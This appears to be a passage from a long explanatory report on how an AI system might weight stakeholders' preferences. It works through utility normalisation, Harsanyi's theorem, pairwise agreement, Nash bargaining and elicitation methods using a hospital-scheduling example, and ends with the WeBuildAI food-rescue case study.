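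Peitler and Schlag (2024) discuss a much starker case in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Five kindergarten children face two outcomes. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If the scale covers only x and y, each of the four has 1 for x and 0 for y, the fifth has the reverse, and x wins by 4 to 1.

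As a remedy, they consider scaling each child's utility over everything that could happen, including outcomes in which one of the other four dies. Losing one toy in 1,001 might then cost a child 0.001, so y scores 4 × 0.999 + 1 = 4.996 and x scores 4. Peitler and Schlag show that both ways of scaling follow from reasonable-looking axioms. They leave open which a planner should adopt, but the toy example counts heavily against scaling over only the available options.

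The wider scale also has problems. The worst thing a scheduling system can do to a patient may be to delay a cancer diagnosis by months, while the worst it can do to the insurer may be to raise costs by 1%. Scaling from 0 to 1 treats these as equal losses. The scale also depends on which outcomes someone lists as possible. If the hospital adds the insurer's bankruptcy, the insurer's preference for B might shrink from 0.1 to 0.01. Peitler and Schlag criticise a rival theory because a planner could justify almost any decision by choosing the reference outcomes. Their own method limits this by using all the outcomes possible in a setting, but a hospital would still have to identify them.

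Even so, Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that scaling each party's gains from 0 to 1 and adding them up is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms about fair and consistent group choice. The rule also gives nobody extra influence for reporting large numbers.

Measuring gains in money isn't neutral either. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, and a regulator could force it to charge everyone $30. Economists measure the benefit to buyers as consumer surplus, the amount they would have been willing to pay beyond the price. The single price cuts students' surplus from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so it raises total surplus by $11,250. But measured as a share of what each group would get if the good were free, students' surplus falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and adults'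 rises from 0.25 to 0.33. On this scale, separate prices are better if there are equal numbers of students and adults. The scale makes a dollar of surplus for students count about six times as much as a dollar for adults.

AI designers face the same choice when they average people's priorities. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) learns a list of criterion weights from each stakeholder, rescales each list so that its squares add up to 1, and averages the lists. It notes that the weights themselves could add up to 1 instead. If one stakeholder cares about only one of two criteria and another cares equally about both, the first stakeholder's list is (1, 0) under either rule. The second's is (0.5, 0.5) if the weights add up to 1 and (0.71, 0.71) if the squares do. Using squares therefore gives the second stakeholder about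 1.4 times as much influence as using sums, even though both averages appear to treat the stakeholders equally.

### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

The usual justification for adding utilities at all is the theorem in Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three premises:

1. Each member of the group has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are conditions for choosing consistently under risk.
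2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice. Under the third premise, the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. All of these are averages over probabilities, and only a weighted sum always combines such averages into another one. For all the weights to be positive, the group must also prefer whatever some members prefer and nobody opposes.

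The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, describes two lotteries for a group of two. In the first, a coin toss decides which person gets a utility of 1 and which gets 0. In the second, it decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. Each person's expected utility is 0.5 either way, so the group must be indifferent between the lotteries, although many people would prefer the second because the two always fare alike. Anyone who cares about equality of outcomes therefore has a reason to reject the weighted sum.

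Another objection, which Harsanyi attributes to Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls, is that these utilities measure only attitudes to gambling. A patient may give a middling appointment a high utility because she dislikes risk, so the hospital can learn little from that utility about how much the appointment would benefit her.

The theorem also leaves the weights open, since any positive weights satisfy it. Mongin (1994) recounts Amartya Sen's objection that it doesn't fix the weights independently of people's utilities. If patients' preferences changed next month, the hospital could change the weights too without violating any premise. Aouad and colleagues add the premise that society treats users symmetrically, which makes the weights equal, and conclude that a reward model should aim for the plain sum of users' utilities. But a plain sum treats users equally only if their utilities are already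 on one scale. Aouad and colleagues also note that the utilities they use describe outcomes that are certain, whereas the theorem is about lotteries.

Caradonna and Raines (2026) argue in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* that the weights are missing because there is no common unit of measurement. On their account, utilities are comparable when some change in the world raises everyone's utility by the same amount. Suppose all four parties want another receptionist, which is worth 0.05 to patients, 0.1 each to clinicians and managers, and 0.02 to the insurer. If each party's utility is rescaled so that the receptionist is worth one unit, choosing policy A over B gains patients 8 units, while clinicians lose 3, managers 5 and the insurer 5. The losses total 13, so B wins. If the unit is instead faster booking software, worth 0.02 to patients and 0.05 to everyone else, patients gain 20 units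 and the others lose 18 in total, so A wins.

The less a party cares about the chosen unit, the more its other gains and losses count. Caradonna and Raines accept that when several units are available, choosing between them requires further economic or moral reasons. Their approach also needs something that every party wants, which a choice between A and B doesn't provide by itself.

Comparing members' gains also offers a way round Arrow's impossibility theorem, which applies when a group knows only how its members rank the options. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) states that, with at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a group ranking while following unanimous preferences, ranking any two options without regard to how people rank the others, and preventing any single member from always getting their way. Sen showed that the result changes once the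 group can compare members' gains or levels of welfare. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another isn't enough, since Peitler and Schlag prove a similar impossibility for people with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities when the group doesn't know how one person's unit of utility compares with another's.

### Two judgements in one number

Ralph Keeney's 2013 paper *Foundations for Group Decision Analysis* also arrives at a weighted sum, even when the group's members disagree about what might happen and which consequences matter. It bases the weights on a comparison of the members' utilities and on each member's relative importance or power in the group.

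Party i's weight, w_i, can be set proportional to c_i × p_i, where c_i converts the party's utility into a common unit and p_i is its importance. Suppose the insurer's weight is one fifth of the patients' weight. The hospital may think that the insurer's range of outcomes, from worst to best, matters only a fifth as much as the patients' range. Or it may think that the ranges matter equally but the insurer deserves a fifth as much consideration. The weighted sum is the same either way, but the insurer could dispute the first view with evidence about its costs, while the second is a claim about its moral or institutional standing. A value profile should therefore record c and p separately and specify whether p stands for importance or power.

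In his 1975 paper, Keeney explains how to obtain the combined weights. An assessor imagines everyone at their worst outcome and asks whose rise from 0 to 1 would be best. If it is the patients', the assessor then asks how far patients would have to rise from 0 to match clinicians rising from 0 to 1. An answer of 0.5 makes the clinicians' weight half the patients'. The assessor asks similar questions about the managers and the insurer, then scales the weights to add up to 1. Swing weighting uses much the same questions to set weights for criteria.

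For Keeney, a "benevolent dictator" such as a hospital board can answer alone, although it has to imagine what 0 and 1 mean to each party. If the parties decide together, they have to agree on the answers, and Keeney admits that sometimes they won't. *A theorem for Bayesian group decisions* (2011) likewise derives a weighted average and leaves the group to set the weights together.

### Agreeing two at a time

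Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria*, make the task smaller by having two people at a time settle on a single number. In their example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, have these utilities for sums of money:

| | $0 | $200 | $500 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The pair | 0 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 1 |

They agree that, as a pair, they value $500 at 0.55. In lottery terms, they would jointly accept $500 in place of a 55% chance of $1,000 and a 45% chance of nothing. By Harsanyi's theorem, the pair's utility is a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's, so Ann's weight a has to satisfy 0.50a + 0.75(1 − a) = 0.55. This gives

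a = (0.75 − 0.55) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.8,

and Ben gets 0.2. The pair's utility for $200 must then be 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24.

Ann and Ben might prefer to compromise on the value of $200 separately, at 0.32 for example. Baucells and Sarin use two lotteries to show why they can't. L1 gives a 60% chance of $500 and otherwise nothing. L2 gives a 75% chance of $200, a 12% chance of $1,000 and a 13% chance of nothing. Both prefer L1, Ann by 0.30 to 0.27 and Ben by 0.45 to 0.42. But with $200 at 0.32, the pair values L1 at 0.33 and L2 at 0.36, so together they would choose the lottery that each likes less. With $200 at 0.24, L2 falls to 0.30 and the pair prefers L1 too.

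For larger groups, Baucells and Sarin assume that if two separate subgroups both prefer an option, the combined group must prefer it too. The rates that pairs of parties agree on can then be multiplied, like exchange rates. In the hospital, suppose patients and clinicians agree that one unit of clinicians' utility is worth 0.5 of a patients' unit. Clinicians and managers agree that one managers' unit is worth 0.6 of a clinicians' unit, and managers and the insurer agree that one insurer's unit is worth 2/3 of a managers' unit. A managers' unit is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of a patients' unit, and an insurer's unit is worth 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. Dividing 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by their total gives weights of 0.5 for patients, 0.25 for clinicians, 0.15 for managers and 0.1 for the insurer. With these weights, policy A wins by 0.04.

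The hospital needed only three agreements to cover all six pairs among its four parties. Any n parties need n − 1 agreements, as long as those agreements link everyone, so a hundred parties would need 99 agreements to cover their 4,950 pairs. With fewer, some pairs would have no exchange rate. Any extra agreement would either repeat what the others already imply or contradict it.

The contradictions could matter a great deal. Suppose patients and managers also meet and settle on 0.6 instead of the 0.3 that the chain implies. If the hospital replaces the agreement between clinicians and managers with this one, the weights become 0.4, 0.2, 0.24 and 0.16, and B wins by about 0.04. Baucells and Sarin say experiments would have to show whether the choice of pairs systematically affects the weights. Until someone runs them, a hospital would be wise to collect more than three agreements and check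 whether they are consistent.

*I suspect most readers will not find the KS solution*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, describes another problem that can arise when parties are merged one at a time. If a coalition averages its utility with each newcomer's, the last to join gets half the weight. With the insurer last, patients and clinicians would hold 1/8 each, managers 1/4 and the insurer 1/2. Giving each of the n members a weight of 1/n removes the incentive to join late, but the members' utilities still need a common scale.

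### When a pair cannot agree

The method assumes that every pair on the chain can reach an agreement. This seems reasonable for everyday gains and losses. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) observe that people often share intuitions about comparing utilities, for instance when they judge progressive taxation fairer than regressive taxation. Harsanyi thinks that philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes, but admits he can't tell whether admirers of a very obscure form of abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim. A patient's dignity and a manager's budget would be harder to compare than a nurse's lost evening and a patient's lost wages, which are both fairly ordinary.

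People used to negotiating may also resist the method, because they usually give way on one issue in return for another, which Baucells and Sarin rule out. If one person gives cost a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and they settle on 0.75 for cost, then safety gets 0.25. On both criteria, the compromise is three quarters of the way from the second person's weights to the first's. Baucells and Sarin therefore recommend showing people everything their agreement implies, including how it would rank the options, and letting them revise it.

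Their main practical example involved a company whose marketing department wanted to launch a product early, while the research department wanted more time for features. They report that having the division's vice president present greatly helped the two sides agree. The resulting weights could therefore reflect the vice president's influence as much as any comparison of utilities. In the hospital, a patients' representative who negotiates with the managers in charge of the budget may likewise accept 0.6 partly because of the managers' authority.

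Two parties who can't agree on one number may still agree on a range. If Ann and Ben can say only that $500 is worth between 0.52 and 0.60 to them, Ann's weight is between 0.6 and 0.92. They can then choose any option that is best at every weight in that range.

### Weights from bargaining

If the parties are going to bargain anyway, the hospital could drop the comparison and ask what a reasonable bargain would be. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over the no-deal outcome:

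(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2) × … × (u_n − d_n),

where d_i is party i's utility if talks fail. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains. The logarithm of u_i − d_i rises at a rate of 1/(u_i − d_i), so near the solution the rule treats small changes as a weighted sum would if party i's weight were proportional to 1/(u_i − d_i).

Suppose the hospital can run policy A in some weeks and policy B in the others, and each party's utility is the average over the weeks. If talks fail, the hospital keeps booking by telephone, and the parties get the no-deal utilities in the table. The product is highest when A runs in about 17% of weeks.

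| Party | No-deal utility | Gain at the solution | Local weight (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Clinicians | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Managers | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Insurer | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

The insurer has nearly three times the managers' weight because it gains so little from the deal. Setting these weights did not require anyone to compare a unit of the insurer's gain with a unit of the managers'. If the patients' scale were three times as long, their gain would triple, their local weight would fall to a third before rescaling, and the hospital would still run the same number of evening clinics. Caradonna and Raines interpret the Nash product as another sum in a common unit, the percentage change in each party's gain, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 for one party counts the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 for another.

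Peitler and Schlag point out that no group preference satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would produce this rule, so it is incompatible with Harsanyi's second premise. The rule is one of several alternatives to the weighted sum that an AI system could use.

Horace Brock's 1980 paper *The Problem of “Utility Weights” in Group Preference Aggregation* connects the bargaining approach to the question of how much weight each party's interests deserve. It distinguishes hypothetical comparisons of utility from operational ones. In his companion theory, *A Game Theoretic Account of Social Justice* (1979), comparisons are part of the concept of justice, but nobody has to make them, because the theory uses game-theoretic solutions that don't require them. The theory combines two old principles, “to each according to their needs” and “to each according to their contribution”, and reinterprets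 the Nash solution.

The Nash formula partly accommodates both need and contribution. A party that has gained little gets a high local weight, which resembles a response to need. A party that contributes a lot can often take its contribution elsewhere, which raises its no-deal utility, so the others must offer it more.

But people can also have a good alternative because they are rich, or a bad one because they are desperate. Suppose the insurer finds another hospital for its customers, so its no-deal utility rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The share of weeks with evening clinics drops from 17% to 10%, although the insurer likes A and B as much as before. Suppose instead that the only other hospital in town closes, and the patients' no-deal utility falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The Nash solution then gives them no evening clinics. Because they are worse off without a deal, daytime clinics already count as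 a large gain for them. Their local weight therefore falls, whereas weighting by need would raise it.

The hospital could replace the real no-deal outcome with a baseline it can defend, such as the access to care that patients are entitled to by law. If that entitlement is worth 0.5 to patients and the other baselines stay the same, evening clinics run in about 36% of weeks. But the baseline now affects the schedule as a weight would, and the hospital has to justify the 0.5 to the clinicians and managers who will work those evenings.

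## Asking people directly for weights

The simplest way to get stakeholder weights is to ask somebody for them. Decision analysts have many methods for asking, nearly all designed to weight criteria, but a hospital can use the same methods to weight parties. Suppose a board member thinks patients should count most, then clinicians, then managers, then the insurer. The table shows the weights this person might get from four methods, rounded to two decimal places.

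| Method | Patients | Clinicians | Managers | Insurer | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing 100 points | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Ranking, with centroid weights | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 | +0.05 |
| Swing weighting | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.04 |
| Pairwise ratios | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.06 | +0.08 |

These weights come from invented answers, but each answer is a natural way to express the same order of priority. The hospital would choose B using the points method and A using any of the others.

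### Points and ranks

The board member divides 100 points among the parties, giving patients 40, clinicians 30, managers 20 and the insurer 10. Each party's weight is its points divided by 100. This method is quick and easy to explain, but people have to keep track of the points they have left while judging the parties. *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012) cites research in which people gave more reliable answers when they rated each item separately from 0 to 100 and the analyst rescaled the ratings afterwards.

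The board member may also have picked 40, 30, 20 and 10 partly because they add up neatly. With 45, 30, 15 and 10, A would win by 0.005. Someone without strong views might write 25 four times, and B would then win by 0.125. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, an experimental study of five weighting methods, lists this tendency to weight everything equally among the main cognitive biases.

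Ranking avoids numbers altogether. The board member only puts the parties in order, and a formula supplies the weights. The best-known formula gives the party in position i out of n a weight of

w_i = (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n) / n.

The board member's ranking is compatible with many sets of weights. At the extremes, patients could have all the weight, patients and clinicians could have 1/2 each, the top three parties could have 1/3 each, or all four could have 1/4 each. Averaging these four extremes gives the centroid weights, which are at the centre of all the sets of weights the ranking allows. Patients get (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.52 and the insurer gets (1/4)/4 = 0.06.

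Riabacke and colleagues note that ranking is less demanding than giving numbers and that groups may find it easier to agree on a ranking than on precise weights. However, a board member who puts patients barely ahead of clinicians and one who cares almost only about patients both end up with a weight of 0.52 for patients.

Centroid weights also depend on how the hospital divides people into groups. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, a doctoral thesis on criterion weights, points out that splitting an item distorts rank-based weights even when the person's judgements are fully consistent. Suppose the board member believes the weights should be 0.4 for patients, 0.3 for clinicians, 0.2 for managers and 0.1 for the insurer, and divides the clinicians' 0.3 into 0.16 for doctors and 0.14 for nurses. The order is now patients, managers, doctors, nurses, insurer. The formula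 for five parties raises the managers' weight from 0.15 to 0.26 and lowers the clinicians' total from 0.27 to 0.25, so B wins by 0.02 even though the board member's views have not changed.

### Swings and ratios

In swing weighting, the board member first answers Keeney's question of which party's improvement from its worst outcome to its best would matter most. The board member gives that improvement 100 points, then scores each other party's improvement from worst to best relative to it. If patients get 100 points, clinicians 50, managers 30 and the insurer 20, the total is 200, and dividing each score by 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1.

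These weights are valid only for the outcomes that 0 and 1 stood for when the board member answered. Suppose the hospital rescales the utilities so that 0 is the worse of A and B for each party and 1 is the better. The patients' swing is then 0.4 of what it was, the clinicians' 0.3, the managers' 0.5 and the insurer's 0.1. The points should therefore become 40, 15, 15 and 2, and A still wins. If the board member repeats 100, 50, 30 and 20 instead, A and B tie.

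People often make this mistake. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe teaching the method to engineering students, who say they understand it but then go back to rating importance in general. Riabacke and colleagues report that people adjust their weights too little when the ranges change, and that no method had yet solved the problem in experiments. A board member asked about a 1% rise in this insurer's costs might instead think about how much insurers matter to hospitals.

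The hospital can record the size of a party's gain separately from the party's importance by first asking how much better off each party would be, then asking whether any party's gains deserve extra weight.

With pairwise ratios, the board member compares two parties at a time. In the most widely used version, Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the board member says which party is more important and picks a phrase for how much more. "Slightly more important" stands for 3, "strongly" for 5, "very strongly" for 7 and "extremely" for 9. Six comparisons cover the four parties, and the entries below the diagonal are the reciprocals of those above it.

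| | Patients | Clinicians | Managers | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| **Clinicians** | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Managers** | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Insurer** | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

No set of weights can match all six answers. If patients count 3 times as much as clinicians, and clinicians 3 times as much as managers, patients should count 9 times as much as managers, but the board member said 5. The analyst therefore needs a compromise.

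The usual compromise is the matrix's principal eigenvector. If the answers were perfectly consistent, each entry would be the ratio of two weights. Multiplying the entries in a party's row by the four weights and adding the results would then give exactly 4 times that party's own weight. With inconsistent answers, a computer looks for the weights that make every row give the same multiple, λ, which is then more than 4. Here the weights are 0.565, 0.262, 0.118 and 0.055. The patients' row gives

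1 × 0.565 + 3 × 0.262 + 5 × 0.118 + 7 × 0.055 = 2.33,

which is 4.12 times 0.565, and the other rows also give 4.12 times their own weights, apart from rounding.

The consistency check measures how far λ is above 4. Saaty's index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), which here is 0.12/3 = 0.04. The analyst divides this by 0.9, roughly the average index for random answers about four items, and accepts the answers if the result is below 0.1. The board member's result is about 0.04.

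The check tests whether the answers are compatible with each other, but not whether "slightly more important" means three times as important. Riabacke and colleagues note that many researchers have questioned this conversion. An alternative called the balanced scale uses 1.5 for "slightly", 2.33 for "strongly" and 4 for "very strongly". Converting the board member's same six verbal answers with that scale gives weights of 0.43, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.12. The answers are then even more consistent, and B wins by 0.01.

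### What experiments have found

Two experiments in the 1990s found that real people's criterion weights also vary with the method. In one, reported in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt, 1991), 200 people weighed attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States by four methods: swing weighting, direct ratios, tradeoffs and pricing out. In the tradeoff method, people adjust one of two hypothetical options until they like both equally, and in pricing out, they put a money value on each improvement.

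Swing weights and ratios were quite consistent and agreed fairly well with other methods. Tradeoff answers were the least consistent, and pricing out produced weights unlike those from the other methods. Yet pricing out came closest to the weights given by managers at the US Department of Energy, which the researchers used as an outside standard. Borcherding and colleagues recommended combining pricing out with carefully supervised tradeoff questions. A hospital couldn't sensibly judge methods by how closely the answers matched its own managers' views, because that would let one party settle everyone's weight.

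Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, ran their experiment over the internet with 407 people, mostly students. Each person named three jobs they might take and chose two to five criteria, such as salary and job security. They then weighted the criteria by direct rating, swing weighting, tradeoffs, pairwise ratios and SMART, which gives the least important criterion 10 points and works upwards.

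All five methods put the same job first for 69% of people, and ranked all three jobs identically for 56%. The methods therefore agree more often than the hospital example might suggest, but for the other 31% of people the top job depended on the method, even with only three jobs to rank.

The weights themselves differed more. In direct rating, swing weighting and tradeoffs, people on average gave the most important criterion between 1.2 and 1.6 times the weight of the second. With pairwise ratios on Saaty's scale, the ratio was nearly 4. On the balanced scale it was between 2.2 and 2.4, although people chose each phrase about as often on one scale as on the other. They seem to have picked the phrase that sounded right without considering the number attached to it.

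Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen think most of the differences come from people's habits with numbers. In swing weighting, 62% of people used only multiples of ten. Someone might give two criteria weights of 100 and 80, then give a third 50. The ratio between the heaviest and lightest criterion grows from 1.25 to 2 just because the list is longer.

The starting number also affects the weights. Pöyhönen's thesis gives the example of someone who writes 10, 20, 40 and 70 when working up from 10, but 100, 90, 80 and 70 when working down from 100. If the board member did this with the hospital's parties, A would win by 0.04 with the numbers that start from 10, and B would win by 0.10 with those that start from 100. Pöyhönen concludes that people often use numbers only to express a ranking, while the theory behind the methods treats the numbers as exact ratios.

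Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe related work that tested swing weighting and SMART on tasks where the correct weights were known. Both methods gave too much weight to minor items and too little to major ones. In their own experiment, 336 people compared apartments, and the weights from the tradeoff procedure depended on whether the questions used the most or least important attribute as a reference. Using both references reduced the bias.

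How criteria are grouped also affects people's answers. Earlier studies reported that a criterion gets more weight when researchers split it into parts, but these studies mostly compared averages across large groups. Pöyhönen objects that an average may be nobody's opinion. If half the board gives the insurer 40 points and the other half gives it none, the average is 20. When Pöyhönen and two colleagues looked at individuals, they found that splitting raised some people's weights and lowered others. In small and very preliminary trials, teaching people about the method reduced the effect.

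Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one method, asking more questions than are needed to calculate the weights, and going back to people about contradictions in their answers. Riabacke and colleagues also discuss letting people give a range, such as 40 to 50 points for patients, which often reflects what they know about their own views better than a single number does.

For groups, Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure that uses both points and ranks. Everyone divides 100 points, and the people with unusual answers explain them. The group votes again until it agrees on a ranking. Everyone then divides the points again to match that ranking, and the analyst averages the results. The group keeps discussing and voting until it accepts the numbers. The analyst records any remaining disagreement and checks whether it would change the decision. Parnell and Trainor say it often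 doesn't.

### From criteria to parties

Nobody in these experiments weighed one group of people against another. Their habits with numbers probably carry over to weighing parties anyway, because a preference for multiples of ten has little to do with what the numbers describe. Splitting a party should also affect the weights, since people who favour certain numbers for four items are likely to favour them for five. Fixing the clinicians' total weight before splitting them would limit this effect too.

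People will probably find ranges harder to judge for parties than for criteria. A student knows roughly what a lower salary would be like, but the board member has to imagine the worst outcome for an insurer and for a patient. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, review a finding that people offer to pay similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wildfowl. The board member might therefore also give patients much the same number of points whether there are 900 of them or 9,000.

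People also tend to dislike losses more than they like comparable gains. In one experiment, everyone chose between the same two new jobs, but researchers varied the job people were asked to imagine leaving. When the old job had a short commute and little company, 70% chose the first new job, compared with 33% when the old job had a long commute and a lot of company. If the hospital already runs evening clinics, the board member may see policy B as a loss for patients and give patients more points than if the clinics were a new idea.

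Self-interest is the biggest difference. A student has no reason to exaggerate how much salary matters in their own choice of job, but a manager who divides 100 points among the hospital's parties is helping to set the managers' own weight. If the hospital averages the answers, an exaggerated one will shift the result.

There is also less to check the answers against. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed people their final scores and asked how well these reflected their opinions, and satisfaction was similar for all the methods. The board member could likewise confirm that giving the insurer 0.1 reflects their own opinion, but that wouldn't show that the insurer deserves 0.1.

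Analysts often avoid deciding how to weight stakeholders against each other. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), researchers interviewed 11 stakeholders individually and used swing weighting to find out how much each objective mattered to them. They then ranked the options separately for each stakeholder and looked for technologies that did consistently well. This works if some option does well for everyone, but the hospital has to choose between A and B, which the parties rank in opposite orders.

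Finally, swing weighting only makes sense for weights on interests, because people have to imagine a swing from a party's worst outcome to its best, and a vote has no such range. Someone deciding how many votes clinicians should get can still divide points, rank the parties or state ratios.

### A food charity in Pittsburgh

One project asked the parties to an algorithm how many votes each should have. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from donors such as shops and school canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. The charity's dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and on a busy day each had more than 100 donations to place. About 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to share the food more fairly, but sending it to needier places could mean longer drives.

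For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year designing the algorithm with the people involved. The charity's staff emailed their contacts, and the researchers took people in the order they replied, while limiting the size of each group and looking for variety. There were 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Three were staff, eight came from recipient organisations, six were volunteers and six came from donors. The three staff were everyone who oversaw donation matching. All but one participant was white, and the 16 who answered a demographic survey had an average household income of $65,700.

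The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally didn't know how the food reached them, and that for privacy reasons the charity had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them, although one of the eight worked at an animal shelter. The researchers planned to include clients in later work.

Each participant built a model that would vote on their behalf. They first compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipient organisations and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since their last donation and several other factors. A program used these choices to estimate how much each factor mattered to that person. Participants could then write their own scoring rule, with points for each factor. Thirteen of them then judged another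 50 to 100 pairs to update the first model.

Fifteen people completed all the sessions. The researchers showed them both of their models without saying which was which, and asked which represented them better. Ten chose the model trained on their answers and five chose the rule they had written. The other eight participants had left early because their jobs or schedules changed, but their trained models still voted in the final algorithm.

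Here too, the method influenced what people said. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote a rule, but gave more attention to travel time when she judged pairs, which reminded her of her daily work. She kept the model trained on the pairs. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rule, although it predicted 76% of his later choices and the trained model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

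### From percentages to votes

When a donation comes in, every model ranks the organisations that could take it. The rankings are combined with the Borda rule, which *Lark* uses. Each option gets points for its place in each ranking, and the option with the most points wins. If one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then a gets 2 points, b gets 3 and c gets 1.

The Borda rule takes account of each voter's whole ranking, which several participants liked. Its best-known weakness is that adding an option can change which of the others wins. Suppose the hospital's parties vote with the centroid weights. Between A and B, A wins by 0.52 to 0.48. The managers then add policy C, daytime clinics that patients can book only by telephone. Everyone thinks C is worse than B, but all the parties except patients prefer it to A. A now scores 2 × 0.52 = 1.04, B scores 0.52 +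 2 × 0.48 = 1.48, and C scores 0.48, so adding C, which nobody ranks first, makes B win. This trick would be harder at the charity, where the options are the organisations that can take the food.

The researchers also asked participants whether everyone's opinion should have equal weight. They first asked this at a workshop with five people, where they explained the Borda rule without using the words "equal" or "democratic", and later asked others in interviews. All but one participant thought the weights should depend on people's roles. The table shows the average answers and the resulting number of votes for each model.

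| Group | Average share | Models | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Lee and colleagues applied these shares by dividing 100 votes among the groups, then dividing each group's votes equally among its members. The algorithm therefore multiplies the Borda points from each staff member's ranking by 46/3, or about 15.3. One staff member has about five times as many votes as one recipient organisation. These vote counts do not measure voting power, which is how often the staff's votes decide the result.

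### Why staff came first

Of the 15 people whose answers the researchers counted, 13 gave staff the most weight. Fourteen, including the donors themselves, put donors last or joint last. Participants favoured staff because staff run the operation and know the whole system. They gave donors little weight because donors have no further part once the food has left. They thought recipients' opinions mattered because recipients have to accept the donations, and volunteers' opinions mattered because drivers deal with both ends of the journey.

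These reasons mostly concern knowledge and involvement, which are grounds for weighting opinions. They are strongest for practical questions, such as how far volunteers will drive. Even on these questions, the staff's knowledge had gaps. They commonly assumed that volunteers would put travel time first, but some volunteers' models gave travel time no more weight than the recipients' needs.

Designing the algorithm also meant deciding how much extra driving is justified to reach people in greater need. Knowing the system helps people estimate what the extra driving involves, but it doesn't settle how much need should count. The staff's models tended to give travel time and the date of the last donation much more weight than anything else, while the other groups' models spread the weight more evenly. Giving staff 46% of the votes therefore gives those two factors more influence. One volunteer,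 who cared most about poverty, income and access to food, said the algorithm was fair because everyone had helped to make it, but she trusted the charity less after seeing the staff's priorities.

The question covered only the four groups that took part, so nobody could give the clients any weight. The clients would have had a strong claim to come first if participants had based their answers on need or on who stood to lose most.

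The influence of the operator's staff also goes beyond their 46% share of the votes because, like the hospital's managers, they control what happens after the vote. The algorithm recommends twelve organisations for each donation, and a dispatcher makes the final choice. Almost all the participants liked this, because a dispatcher may have information that the program lacks. One staff member said she might use the other groups' rankings to choose between two similar organisations.

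Fifteen answers are enough to show that these participants broadly agreed on who should come first and last. Self-interest can't explain why staff came first, since at least 10 of the 13 people who put them first were not staff. But the average weight of 46% for staff is much less certain. If the 3 staff members had each asked for 70%, the other 12 participants would have needed to give staff only 40% on average to produce that figure. The five-point gap between recipients and volunteers could easily disappear if a few of the participants were different.

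The participants were also unusual because they came from the charity's contact list and had volunteered for a long project with it. Eight of them came to see the charity more favourably as the work went on. They were informed, but probably also more willing than other people to trust the staff. We can't tell from the results what the charity's clients would have said, or what weights another charity should use.

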